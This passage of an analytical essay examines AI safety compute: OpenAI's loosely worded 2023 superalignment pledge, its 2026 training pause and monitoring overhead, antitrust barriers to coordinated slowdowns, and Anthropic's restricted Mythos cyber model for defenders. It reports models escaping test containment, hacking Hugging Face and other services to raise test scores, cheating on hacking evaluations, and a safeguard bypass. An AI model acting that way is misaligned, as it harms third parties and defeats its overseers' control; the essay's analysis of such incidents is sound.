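But in 2023 the compute was for aligning superintelligence, and OpenAI had described the new team's work as an addition to its existing work on making ChatGPT safer and preventing misuse, bias and disinformation. By August 2024 the promise covered safety efforts in general, which could include much work that OpenAI would have done anyway. Leike had told Filan that more than a hundred people, and perhaps hundreds, were working on aligning the company's current models, largely by training them on people's ratings of their answers. The same training made ChatGPT a better product. If it counted as safety, OpenAI might have reached 20% without giving superintelligence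 alignment any more compute.

It had also become unclear what the 20% was a percentage of. The senators' question and Altman's post both left out the words "secured to date". Even Wiblin, who asked Leike about those words, said in his introduction to the interview that OpenAI would give over 20% of its computational resources to the project.

### How much the wording matters

OpenAI did not say how much compute it had secured by July 2023. The nearest public estimate is for the end of that year. OpenAI has disclosed the electrical capacity of the data centers it rents, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. From these figures, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 400,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains that the conversion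 assumes OpenAI's additions each year had the same mix of chips as Nvidia's sales.

If OpenAI promised a fifth of 100,000 H100-equivalents, it promised 20,000. That was 20% of its compute at the end of 2023, 5% a year later and 1.2% at the end of 2025.

The true starting amount may have been larger, because it included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. Doubling the estimate to 200,000 H100-equivalents would raise the share at the end of 2025 to only 2.4%. For that share to be even 5%, OpenAI would need to have secured 425,000 H100-equivalents by July 2023, more than it was using at the end of 2024.

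It was also unclear how OpenAI would spread the compute over the four years. One of Kahn's sources said nobody ever told the team whether it would get 20% each year, 5% each year, or perhaps 1% or 2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth. (The last version shows how loosely someone could read the promise and is not an estimate of what the team received.) The table applies each reading to a starting amount of 100,000 H100-equivalents and adds the literal reading of Altman's 2024 post.

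| Reading of the promise | H100-equivalents owed, end of 2023 | H100-equivalents owed, end of 2025 | Share of OpenAI's compute, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of current compute | 20,000 | 340,000 | 20% |
| 20% of the 2023 amount, every year | 20,000 | 20,000 | 1.2% |
| 5% of the 2023 amount, every year | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0.3% |
| 1% of the 2023 amount for three years, then 17% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.06% |

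By the end of 2025, the most generous reading required 340 times as much compute as the least generous one.

At $1.50 to $3.00 an hour, the range that Denain and Wu used for 2024 and 2025, running 20,000 H100-equivalents for a year would cost about $260 million to $530 million. That is around 1% or less of the $50 billion that OpenAI has committed to spend on compute in 2026. In late 2023, the same chips were a fifth of OpenAI's compute, and the company was trying to serve a fast-growing number of ChatGPT users. The executives were therefore refusing chips when keeping the promise would have taken the largest share of the company's compute. By the end of 2025, OpenAI's whole fleet could have delivered four years of computing by 20,000 H100-equivalents in about 17 days.

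Waiting can be sensible, because an hour of compute in 2027 will run a far better AI researcher than an hour in 2023, when Leike's team found GPT-4 "just not very useful" for alignment research. The four years do not end until July 2027, so OpenAI can still keep the literal promise, and on a narrow reading it may already have done so. But Leike told Filan that the team planned to find ways of aligning an automated researcher within two years and to have one mostly finished in about three. That work had to come before the large-scale use of AI labor, because nobody should hand alignment research to a system they cannot trust. Compute that arrived in the fourth year would therefore have been too late for it.

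### What a pledge must state so that outsiders can check it

A developer that wanted people to believe a similar promise would need to say what the share is a percentage of. A percentage of current compute grows with the company, but outsiders can check it only if the company discloses how much compute it uses. A developer could avoid that disclosure by promising a fixed quantity, such as 100 million H100-equivalent hours every quarter, which would be about 2.7% of what OpenAI could have run at the end of 2025. It would then have to raise the number regularly, or the promise would become trivial, as the 2023 one did. With either kind of promise, the developer should count only the hours that researchers actually used, since chips reserved for a team produce no research while they sit idle.

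The timing of the compute matters as much as the total amount, and a minimum for each quarter would prevent a company from postponing everything to the last year. Researchers sometimes need a few months of small trials before a large experiment, so they could carry forward a limited number of unused compute hours. OpenAI already budgeted compute every quarter, so quarterly minimums would have required no new planning system.

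The hardest part is defining safety. A company could report separately on research into future systems, safety training for current products, and the monitoring of models in use. All three reduce risk, but a large figure for one can hide a tiny figure for another. In August 2026, for instance, OpenAI again attached a figure of 20% to safety, according to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). That figure was the extra compute needed for monitoring and is unrelated to the share promised for alignment research in 2023. A legal quota would need an equally clear definition, and companies would have a stronger reason to stretch it.

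A compute pledge should also specify who controls the chips. The Superalignment team had to ask for compute from executives who were also responsible for the company's other research and its products. A firmer pledge would give the head of safety research a compute budget that other executives could not take back without a board vote. A team with guaranteed chips may waste them, but letting it return chip hours it does not need would reduce the waste and leave the decision with the people who know what the research requires.

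Finally, someone outside the company needs to verify a pledge. Leike told Filan that his own team was poorly placed to audit OpenAI's AI systems because it was not independent, and that people easily convince themselves of what they have an incentive to believe. He was talking about model safety, but the same problem applies to a company's account of its own compute use. An auditor could compare the compute budget with a sample of the jobs that ran on the chips, and publish the totals without revealing what the experiments found. The 2023 promise had no such arrangement, so the public learned about the refusals only when employees risked their shares to talk to a reporter.

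The leading developers' published safety plans, as Cotra observed, contain no firm promise of this kind.

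## OpenAI's shift of compute to safety in August 2026

Three years after the pledge it did not keep, OpenAI slowed some of its own training and moved compute to safety. This is good evidence that a company with a lot of AI labor will sometimes devote a larger share of it to defense. But OpenAI did so only after a serious accident, and most of what is known about the compute is about protecting OpenAI's own research.

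### From the hack to the restart

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could attack computer systems. The models escaped the closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, along with several other services. They were trying to score higher on the test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

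OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company then immediately stopped its frontier models from doing any research work that involved running code or using tools with internet access, before deciding job by job what could resume. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on the newest models it meant to release.

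On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, an unreleased model that was not involved in the Hugging Face incident. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that OpenAI's safety policy had committed it to pausing development at that point.

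OpenAI made the slowdown public on August 18. The two-week pause was over by then, but the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while smaller runs tested the new safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company restarted the large run on August 28, after tightening its safety and security requirements, but continued to hold back some smaller experiments. OpenAI released Astra on September 3.

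The large run was for future versions of Astra, so OpenAI could release the first version without it. Altman had said in August that the slowdown would mainly affect later models. But OpenAI also delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and Forlini reports that OpenAI had never paused AI development over safety before.

### How much compute moved

OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research, but it did not quantify them. The compute involved in the two-week pause can be roughly estimated from OpenAI's $50 billion compute budget for 2026, which comes to $1.9 billion every two weeks. If research takes half of that, and final training runs take a tenth of research, as Epoch AI's estimates for earlier years suggest, two weeks of final training uses about $100 million of compute. The true figure could be much higher, because reinforcement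 learning may take a larger share now than it did in 2024. The chips were free to do other work during the pause, so OpenAI's main loss was probably time.

Altman told the journalist Alex Heath that OpenAI had "shifted a lot of compute" to alignment research and new monitoring systems, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's AI newsletter, thezvi. Altman also said that many researchers had moved, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI slows the frontier to regain control*. He did not say how much compute or how many researchers.

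OpenAI also gave safety researchers priority for scarce secure computing. Many jobs involving Astra could not run until engineers had moved them to more secure parts of OpenAI's computing system, and OpenAI moved safety and alignment jobs first. For a few weeks, this put safety research ahead of capabilities research, the reverse of what Leike's team had experienced.

OpenAI published a figure only for monitoring, in which AI systems watch other AI systems for dangerous behavior. It estimated that monitoring used roughly 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored, though this varied widely by type of work. The 20% figure is easily mistaken for a much bigger commitment. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon alluded to the 2023 promise by joking that the company had achieved "superalignment".

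Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, uses 30,000 of them for inference that it has to monitor, and needs one monitoring chip for every five of those. Monitoring then needs 6,000 chips, or 6% of the company's compute, which the company has to take from the 70,000 chips that do everything else. If it monitored only 10,000 chips' worth of inference, monitoring would take 2%. Even if the company did nothing except monitored inference, monitoring would take about 17% of all compute, not 20%, because one chip in every six would be monitoring the other five.

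OpenAI did not disclose what share of its compute it monitors, as The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out. The rules cover reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and any use of Astra with tools. *Will Anthropic slow down?* (Heath, 2026) notes that this is only part of OpenAI's internal inference but still calls the monitoring a substantial tax. If the 30% in the example were right for OpenAI, monitoring would cost about $3 billion a year.

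That would be a lot of money for safety, but none of it would fund alignment research. Monitoring is an operating cost of capabilities work, and it rises when a company trains more. A developer that doubled its monitored training would also double its monitoring costs, and could report that it had doubled its safety spending.

It is also hard to know what the extra alignment compute achieved. In one of OpenAI's tests, models got very hard hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to cheat 56% of the time, and Astra never did. But OpenAI credits several long-running lines of alignment work for Astra's good behavior, so researchers must have done much of that work well before August.

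### Why OpenAI slowed down

Altman presented the decision as a matter of principle, saying that safety was "more important than any company's momentum." He also said that OpenAI's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", which he would have had little reason to volunteer if he only wanted to protect the company's reputation. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, went further in September, writing in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, and that OpenAI would hold back on its own when necessary.

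The security researcher Joshua Saxe instead attributed the pause to ordinary self-interest. He argued that no company wants to train models that break out of their containers, work together against their users, and expose the company to security breaches and lawsuits. He was glad that the pause had not depended on enlightened leaders, because the public could not rely on having them.

Mowshowitz agrees that OpenAI had little choice, but he does not find this reassuring. He thinks OpenAI had been less cautious than even a selfish company should be, and was now, after a disaster, moving toward the level of caution that best served its own interests. He credits the company for taking an expensive first step, and suggests that a company that learns to slow down when it has to may later do so voluntarily.

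The timing supports Saxe and Mowshowitz's view. OpenAI was already concerned about misaligned AI, but it tightened its controls only after its models had attacked other companies, and it restarted the large run within weeks. That does not prove bad faith, since the new safeguards may have been good enough by then. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that pacing should mean taking as long as necessary to meet a safety standard. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports a warning from Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, that market pressure would help decide how long such efforts lasted.

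Freedman also thought that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left if there had been no pause. Several senior safety staff had recently left. If he is right, conscience and self-interest partly overlapped, because the employees' principles had become a business problem for OpenAI.

Legal and political risk probably also mattered. OpenAI's models had broken into other companies' systems, and members of Congress were promoting an "AI Kill Switch" bill. Just over a week before OpenAI's announcement, Senator Bernie Sanders had threatened Senate action against companies that failed to slow down, according to TechSpot. That threat may have influenced the announcement, but it came too late to explain the first pause, which Altman was already discussing in July. The government had also shown it could disrupt a developer's business. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had to suspend two models for several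 weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 (Fortune, 2026).

Anthropic at first seemed to be doing the opposite. Four days before OpenAI's announcement, it published a 186-page risk report in which it concluded that its most capable models did not require a pause as long as it followed the safeguards in the report. It was also heavily using an unreleased model, "Model 2", internally, and that model did noticeably better than its best public model on many internal tasks, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Heath thought Anthropic's alignment work might be ahead of OpenAI's, its models might be too weak to show the same problems, or it might have seen warning signs and kept quiet.

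The companies differed less than it had seemed. On August 31, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) disclosed that the company had also paused the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks, after its models gained unauthorized access to real systems during tests. Most of that training had since resumed. In April, before any of these incidents became public, Anthropic had also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers from training to safeguards, because it feared that well-resourced attackers would target its strongest model. By early summer, most of the teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work.

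Two competitors thus made similar changes when their models caused similar trouble, which suggests that the trouble mattered more than the character of either company's leaders. This kind of reaction should help defenders whenever an AI failure is obvious and hurts the developer. It would help much less against misalignment that nobody has noticed, or against risks that fall mainly on other people, such as engineered pathogens, because a developer would have to give up compute without a recent disaster to prompt it.

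### Who the compute protected

OpenAI's new monitors watched its own models, and its new security measures protected its own research clusters. Outsiders benefited to the extent that another escape became less likely. Such controls would have helped Hugging Face in July. But none of this gave hospitals or power companies any AI labor to find the flaws in their own software. OpenAI's alignment research could help other developers if the company publishes the results, and it said in August that it planned to share substantially more.

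Outside defenders were even slightly worse off, because they had to wait longer for Astra, and OpenAI then limited who could use its strongest security skills. Pachocki considers the need for defensive systems the strongest argument for training smarter models quickly. He writes that defenders have limited time to use the best available models to secure critical systems. If so, a pause that makes a developer's own research safer can also leave defenders elsewhere with less time. The delay hurts them less if attackers must also wait for models of similar strength.

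### Why rivals find it hard to act together

A developer that moves compute to safety alone risks falling behind. Suppose two companies each use 100,000 chips for capabilities research. If one moves 20,000 of them to safety, its rival has 25% more chips for building its next model. If both move 20,000, neither gains on the other, and 40,000 chips are used for safety. Both companies might prefer this outcome and still not reach it, because each would do better commercially if only the other moved its chips.

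More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies described this problem in "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter published in late July. They cited "intense competitive pressure" against slowing down alone and asked the U.S. government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development. Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories asked for the means to slow down later, not an immediate slowdown. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter within hours, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026).

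The tools matter because no company can see what its rivals' chips are doing. In the example, a company that had promised to move 20,000 chips could quietly leave them on capabilities research. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, told Nolan that the August pauses were a good first step. But he wanted predictable slowdowns that outsiders can verify, rather than ad hoc decisions by each company.

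Antitrust law is another obstacle. It is partly meant to stop competitors from agreeing to compete less, and a joint promise to spend less compute on better products can look like such an agreement. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), Felstead warned that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter developers from testing models together, sharing information or pooling resources, even when the benefits are clear. By June 2026, he was asking whether the companies could lawfully agree to pause. Yet in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026), he argued that policymakers already had the tools to remove the fear of liability.

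On September 3, the sponsors of AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California urged developers to negotiate a joint framework for slowing down, with outside verification. They argued in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) that AI was advancing too fast to wait for governments. But a statement by five state legislators could not protect developers from a federal antitrust suit.

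On September 12, Dario Amodei published an essay that called for the industry to cooperate on slowing down and requested a narrow antitrust waiver so that the companies could discuss it. He wanted the U.S. government to mediate the talks "or at least enable" them. Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day.

Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their argument that the executives had made an illegal deal and that slower progress would reduce the value of what subscribers pay for. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself or, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation.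 Under their theory, though, a developer may not first secure a promise from its rivals to slow down too.

The suit may well fail, since executives who praise the same idea in public have not necessarily agreed to anything. A signed promise to keep capabilities research below a certain share of compute would be easier to challenge in court, because the plaintiffs would not have to prove that an agreement existed. A promise to buy extra chips for safety might be easier to defend, since it need not slow the companies' products. But while chips are scarce, the companies would usually have to take those chips from other uses.

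A legal minimum would avoid much of this difficulty. If a government required every large developer to devote some share of its compute to safety, the companies would not need to agree with one another, and none would lose ground to a domestic rival by complying. Pachocki similarly calls for widely mandated safety standards, which auditors, government agencies or international bodies would enforce. But a purely national rule would not bind foreign developers. American companies and policymakers fear that slowing down would give China the lead, so such a rule could face the same objection as a unilateral pause.

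### Whether the shift lasted

It is unclear how much of the shift lasted into the winter. OpenAI lifted the hold on its largest run before the end of August. In late September, Fortune reported that OpenAI's agents had again escaped from a secure test environment and that the company was pausing training a second time. OpenAI was evidently still willing to pause training, but its August safeguards had not prevented another escape.

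OpenAI probably kept using compute for monitoring after the pauses ended, because it had made monitoring a condition of its most important training. It also extended monitoring to customers' use of Astra. If those rules stayed in force, monitoring will have used more compute as OpenAI gave more work to its strongest models.

No such rule applied to alignment research. OpenAI did not say in its August and September accounts how much compute alignment research had before the incident, how much it gained, or how long it would keep the increase, so the extra compute may have gone back to capabilities research by December.

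## Claude Mythos: a restricted model shared among defenders and government

Little of the compute that OpenAI moved in August 2026 helped anyone outside the company. Four months earlier, Anthropic had trained a model with unusual hacking skills and let a group of outside defenders use it before anyone else, with generous credits. Most other defenders lacked permission to use it, which came from Anthropic at first and later depended on the US government as well.

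### Why Anthropic withheld the model

On April 7, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that the company did not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available. Anthropic had trained it as a general-purpose model and attributed its hacking ability to its skill at coding and reasoning. Within a few weeks, the model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's developers), including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. The model could also combine several flaws in Linux to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of a machine.

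Anthropic did not yet have safeguards that could reliably stop attackers from misusing such a model. It also expected other developers to build similar ones soon, and some might release theirs without safeguards. It therefore gave defenders a head start to fix their software before attackers had equally good tools.

The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep cyberattacks from beginning to end. This independent result matters because calling a model too dangerous to sell is also good advertising, and The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026) notes that some people accused Anthropic of exaggerating.

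Besides Anthropic, the announcement named 11 partners. They were the software and cloud companies Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services, the hardware makers Apple, Nvidia, Cisco and Broadcom, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source projects. Over 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access to the model and could use it on their own code and on open-source software.

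### What $100 million in credits buys

Anthropic promised the participants up to $100 million in credits. After that, they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

If spent only on output, $100 million would buy 800 billion tokens. One agent writing 50 tokens per second continuously would need about 500 years to produce them. These figures overstate the labor, because an agent looking for flaws reads far more than it writes. The table therefore includes the price of input, using the same three context lengths as Epoch AI's estimate of the world's token output.

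| Tokens read for every 1,000 written | Price of reading and writing them | Output tokens for $100 million | Years of work for one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.125 | 800 billion | 507 |
| 8,000 | $0.325 | 308 billion | 195 |
| 25,000 | $0.75 | 133 billion | 85 |
| 128,000 | $3.325 | 30 billion | 19 |

The lower rows are somewhat pessimistic, since developers usually charge much less for text that a model has already processed. An agent running continuously works about four times as many hours as a full-time employee, so 85 years of agent work from the credits would still give each of 50 organizations the equivalent of about seven extra employees for a year.

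The full $100 million was a small sum for Anthropic, equal to 1.7% of the $6 billion it reportedly spent on compute in the second quarter of 2026, or 0.6% of its spending in the second and third quarters together.

These percentages compare a list price with a cost. If Anthropic's gross margin on Mythos Preview was 40%, the figure Epoch AI used for Anthropic's 2025 sales, $100 million of use would cost the company about $60 million to provide. But Anthropic was short of capacity in April. If it could have sold the same chip time to paying customers, the opportunity cost of the credits was closer to the full price.

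At Mythos Preview's list price, an audit in which the model reads 25 million tokens and writes one million would cost $750. That is negligible for Microsoft, but a volunteer who maintains a free program might not be able to afford even one audit without credits. Mythos 5, which replaced Mythos Preview in June, cost less than half as much per token.

### The White House objection

Federal agencies also wanted Mythos, although the government was in a dispute with Anthropic. The Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk after Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic could still work with civilian agencies, and Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* reported in April that the company and the government were discussing terms. The Departments of Energy and the Treasury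 help protect the power grid and the financial system, and they could use the model to find weaknesses in those systems. An unnamed official said that every agency except the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models.

In late April, the Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that Anthropic had proposed giving about 70 more companies access to Mythos, which would have brought the total to around 120, and that the White House opposed this. An unnamed administration official confirmed the opposition to Bloomberg, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*.

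One of the White House's two reported objections was that more users would mean more opportunities for misuse. This worry had some basis, because a few people in a private online forum had reportedly gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced the limited release. Anthropic said it was investigating.

The other objection was that Anthropic did not have enough compute to serve 120 organizations without making the model less useful to the government. The National Security Agency (NSA) was already using the model. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits*, citing the Journal, reports that the president's AI adviser David Sacks and other officials believed that Anthropic had less compute than its competitors and that its new deals with Amazon, Google and Broadcom would take time to help.

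Anthropic contradicted this on the record. A spokesperson told Axios that "compute is not a constraint" and that the company was talking with the government about adding more participants (*Washington has a new Anthropic problem*). Officially, the White House said only that it was balancing innovation and security while cooperating with the private sector. The claim that the government wanted to protect its own use rests on unnamed sources. Several news organizations repeated it, but most were relaying the Journal's story, so the repetition adds little evidence.

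A rough calculation suggests that 70 more companies would not have strained Anthropic's total capacity. If the first 50 organizations used all of their credits, they would average $2 million each. Another 70 at that rate would use $140 million of AI labor at list prices, about 2% of what Anthropic reportedly spent on compute in the second quarter. A few very heavy users could have raised that total, and Mythos Preview may have needed specific chips that were scarce.

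But Anthropic was already rationing its ordinary subscribers' usage, so both sides could have been partly right. Compute would have constrained Mythos unless Anthropic was willing to take chips from its other customers. The government was most plausibly worried about who would get priority when Anthropic's chips were busy.

It is also hard to say how much of the government's own use was defensive. *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported in June that testing with Mythos had found flaws in classified systems, which is a defensive use. But the NSA both protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones, and knowing about a flaw can help it do either.

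On June 2, Anthropic added about 150 organizations, more than twice the number in a plan the White House had reportedly opposed five weeks earlier. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) refers to several weeks of close collaboration with the government and others, and states that each new organization had to meet security standards before getting access. It does not mention compute. Anthropic had agreed in May to rent the Colossus 1 data center, which may have eased the compute shortage, but tighter security or better relations with the White House could also explain the change.

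If the unnamed officials described the dispute accurately, the government tried to keep about 70 companies from using Mythos to defend themselves, partly to protect its own supply. It seems to have relied on persuasion in April, and it used the law in June.

### The June order

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of the model, and began offering Glasswing members Mythos 5. Fable 5 refused most security work, while Mythos 5 was less restricted. Three days later, Anthropic received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had to turn off the models for everyone to be sure of complying. According to GovConWire, Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time.

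The government feared people could get around Fable 5's safeguards. PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive* reports that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, had told White House officials that researchers had found a way to do so. Anthropic said the technique was essentially to ask the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws, and that it had turned up only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. If that description is right, the government shut down the models over a request that defenders make every day.

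Two weeks later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). About 200 firms had access to Mythos through Glasswing before the order. Around 100 organizations regained access, all of them American and all operating or defending critical infrastructure (Engadget, 2026, *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*). The government lifted the export controls on June 30, but Anthropic still had to coordinate with it before restoring Mythos 5 to the remaining American and foreign partners (Enterprise AI World, *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*).

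The order did not apply to Anthropic's other models, so partners that still had Mythos Preview could presumably have kept using it. The interruption lasted only two weeks, but that is about 4% of a 12-month critical period, and the defenders had no warning. The government also had a stronger claim on future models after the dispute. According to GovConWire, Anthropic then made four commitments to the government, including early access to models for testing before their release.

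### More flaws than people could fix

While Anthropic and the government argued over who could use Mythos, the organizations that already had it were finding flaws faster than they could deal with them. In a May 22 update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that it and its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model.

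Anthropic concluded that verifying, disclosing and patching flaws had replaced finding them as the limit on progress. In its own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects, the number of flaws that reached each step fell quickly.

| Step, as of May 22 | High- or critical-severity flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview flagged | 6,202 |
| People had assessed | 1,752 |
| People had confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
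| Anthropic had disclosed to maintainers | 530 |
| Maintainers had patched | 75 |

The rows do not form a perfect sequence, because the 530 disclosures include unchecked reports that some maintainers asked for. Of the flaws that people assessed, 90.6% were real and 62.4% were as serious as the model had estimated. At the same rate, about 2,800 of the flaws that nobody had yet assessed would also be real and serious.

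To check a flaw, Anthropic or one of six outside security firms reproduced it, judged how serious it was, looked for an existing fix and wrote a report. The maintainer then had to design a patch, which took two weeks on average for a serious flaw. Many maintainers are volunteers who were already dealing with large numbers of worthless AI-generated bug reports. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

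The count of 75 patches makes the problem look somewhat worse than it was. Developers usually get 90 days to fix a flaw before its finder makes it public, and most of that time remained. Anthropic's count also missed some patches that maintainers released without an announcement. Still, the company acknowledged that it was adding work to an overloaded system.

Large companies had the same trouble. ProPublica's *Anthropic’s New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever* (2026) describes a recording of a mid-May Microsoft meeting at which a manager spoke of "a mad dash" to patch bugs as fast as Mythos Preview found them. In April, the model had found 90 critical and 141 important bugs in SharePoint, the company's collaboration software. Microsoft dealt with the worst ones first. Vinh Nguyen, an adviser to Anthropic and a former NSA official, warned that this approach could understate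 the danger, because an attacker with a model like Mythos can combine four minor flaws into a serious one. Microsoft replied that it had long considered such combinations.

By October, the totals had grown to at least 129,000 verified flaws found by Glasswing partners from April through July and another 5,500 found by Anthropic's open-source scans, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). Reviewers had so far rated more than 33,000 of them high or critical. Only some partners answered the survey behind the 129,000 figure, and Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher.

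The open-source backlog had hardly improved. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) counts more than 29,000 candidate flaws, of which people had reviewed about 6,000. That left about 23,000 unreviewed, as many as the model had listed in total by May. When Anthropic (2026) launched a broader security program in October, it conceded that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

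It is hard to measure how much safer the fixes made anyone, and a count of flaws, even verified ones, is a poor measure. Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only 2 of 300 flaws credited to Anthropic or Glasswing, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Defenders may have patched the rest in time, or attackers may never have had much use for them.

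### Whether AI labor was the scarce input

If the partners found more flaws than they could fix, they were short of people, so it seems odd to call this a case of scarce AI labor.

That is right for the partners' search for flaws. If they had spent the full $100 million in credits by the end of July and nothing more, each of the 129,000 verified flaws would have cost about $775 in AI labor. If an engineer who costs $800 a day needs two days to verify, fix and test a flaw, the human labor costs about twice as much as the search. More credits would have made the backlog longer without making the software safer.

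But the shortage of people depends on which tasks AI can take over. For example, a security team with 1,000 working hours a month can deal with 100 flaws if each takes five hours to find, two to verify and three to patch. If AI does all the searching, the team can deal with 200, and adding more search agents will not raise that number. If AI also verifies the flaws and writes the patches, leaving people one hour of review per flaw, the team can deal with 1,000. The increase from 200 to 1,000 requires more AI labor, and people must trust it to verify and patch flaws.

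By June, many Glasswing partners were using Mythos Preview to write patches. Customers of Claude Security, a scanning tool that Anthropic sells to businesses, used the weaker Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Not all of those flaws were serious, so the figure is not entirely comparable with the 75 open-source patches. Anthropic attributes most of the difference in speed to who owns the code. A business can change its own code as soon as it likes, while an outsider who finds a flaw in an open-source project has to persuade a volunteer to fix it.

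It is not yet safe to leave patching entirely to AI. The Hacker News cites work by the security companies 1Password and Veracode showing that AI-written patches can introduce new risks. Patches also don't protect users until they install them, and the open-weight model GLM 5.3 exploited that delay in its attacks on Firefox.

The backlog is also no evidence about defenders who did not have the model. A hospital software company outside Glasswing may have had engineers ready to fix its code but no equally good way to find the flaws. Giving that company access would have made its product safer without adding to a volunteer's workload. For such organizations, the scarce input was permission to use AI labor that Microsoft had in abundance.

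Even those with access had little time. The Microsoft engineers believed that the rest of the world would catch up on May 31, and one manager urged them to do as much good as possible in the remaining two weeks. That date was 54 days after Glasswing's announcement, while the industry normally allows 90 days to fix a single flaw. Anthropic was less pessimistic in June, when it expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

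### Who had to wait

Anthropic chose organizations whose failure would hurt the most people. For most of the 150 that joined in June, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to ration the model because a fix in widely used software protects everyone who installs it. But it does less to protect a town's water utility or a regional hospital that runs software nobody else uses.

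Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced security tools. Glasswing had about 200 participants, so it served at most about one in a thousand of them. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organizations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, which favors those with good connections. OpenAI was vetting defenders for its own models in a similar way. Anthropic declined to name the 150 groups it added, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), so outsiders could not check whether it had applied its criteria consistently.

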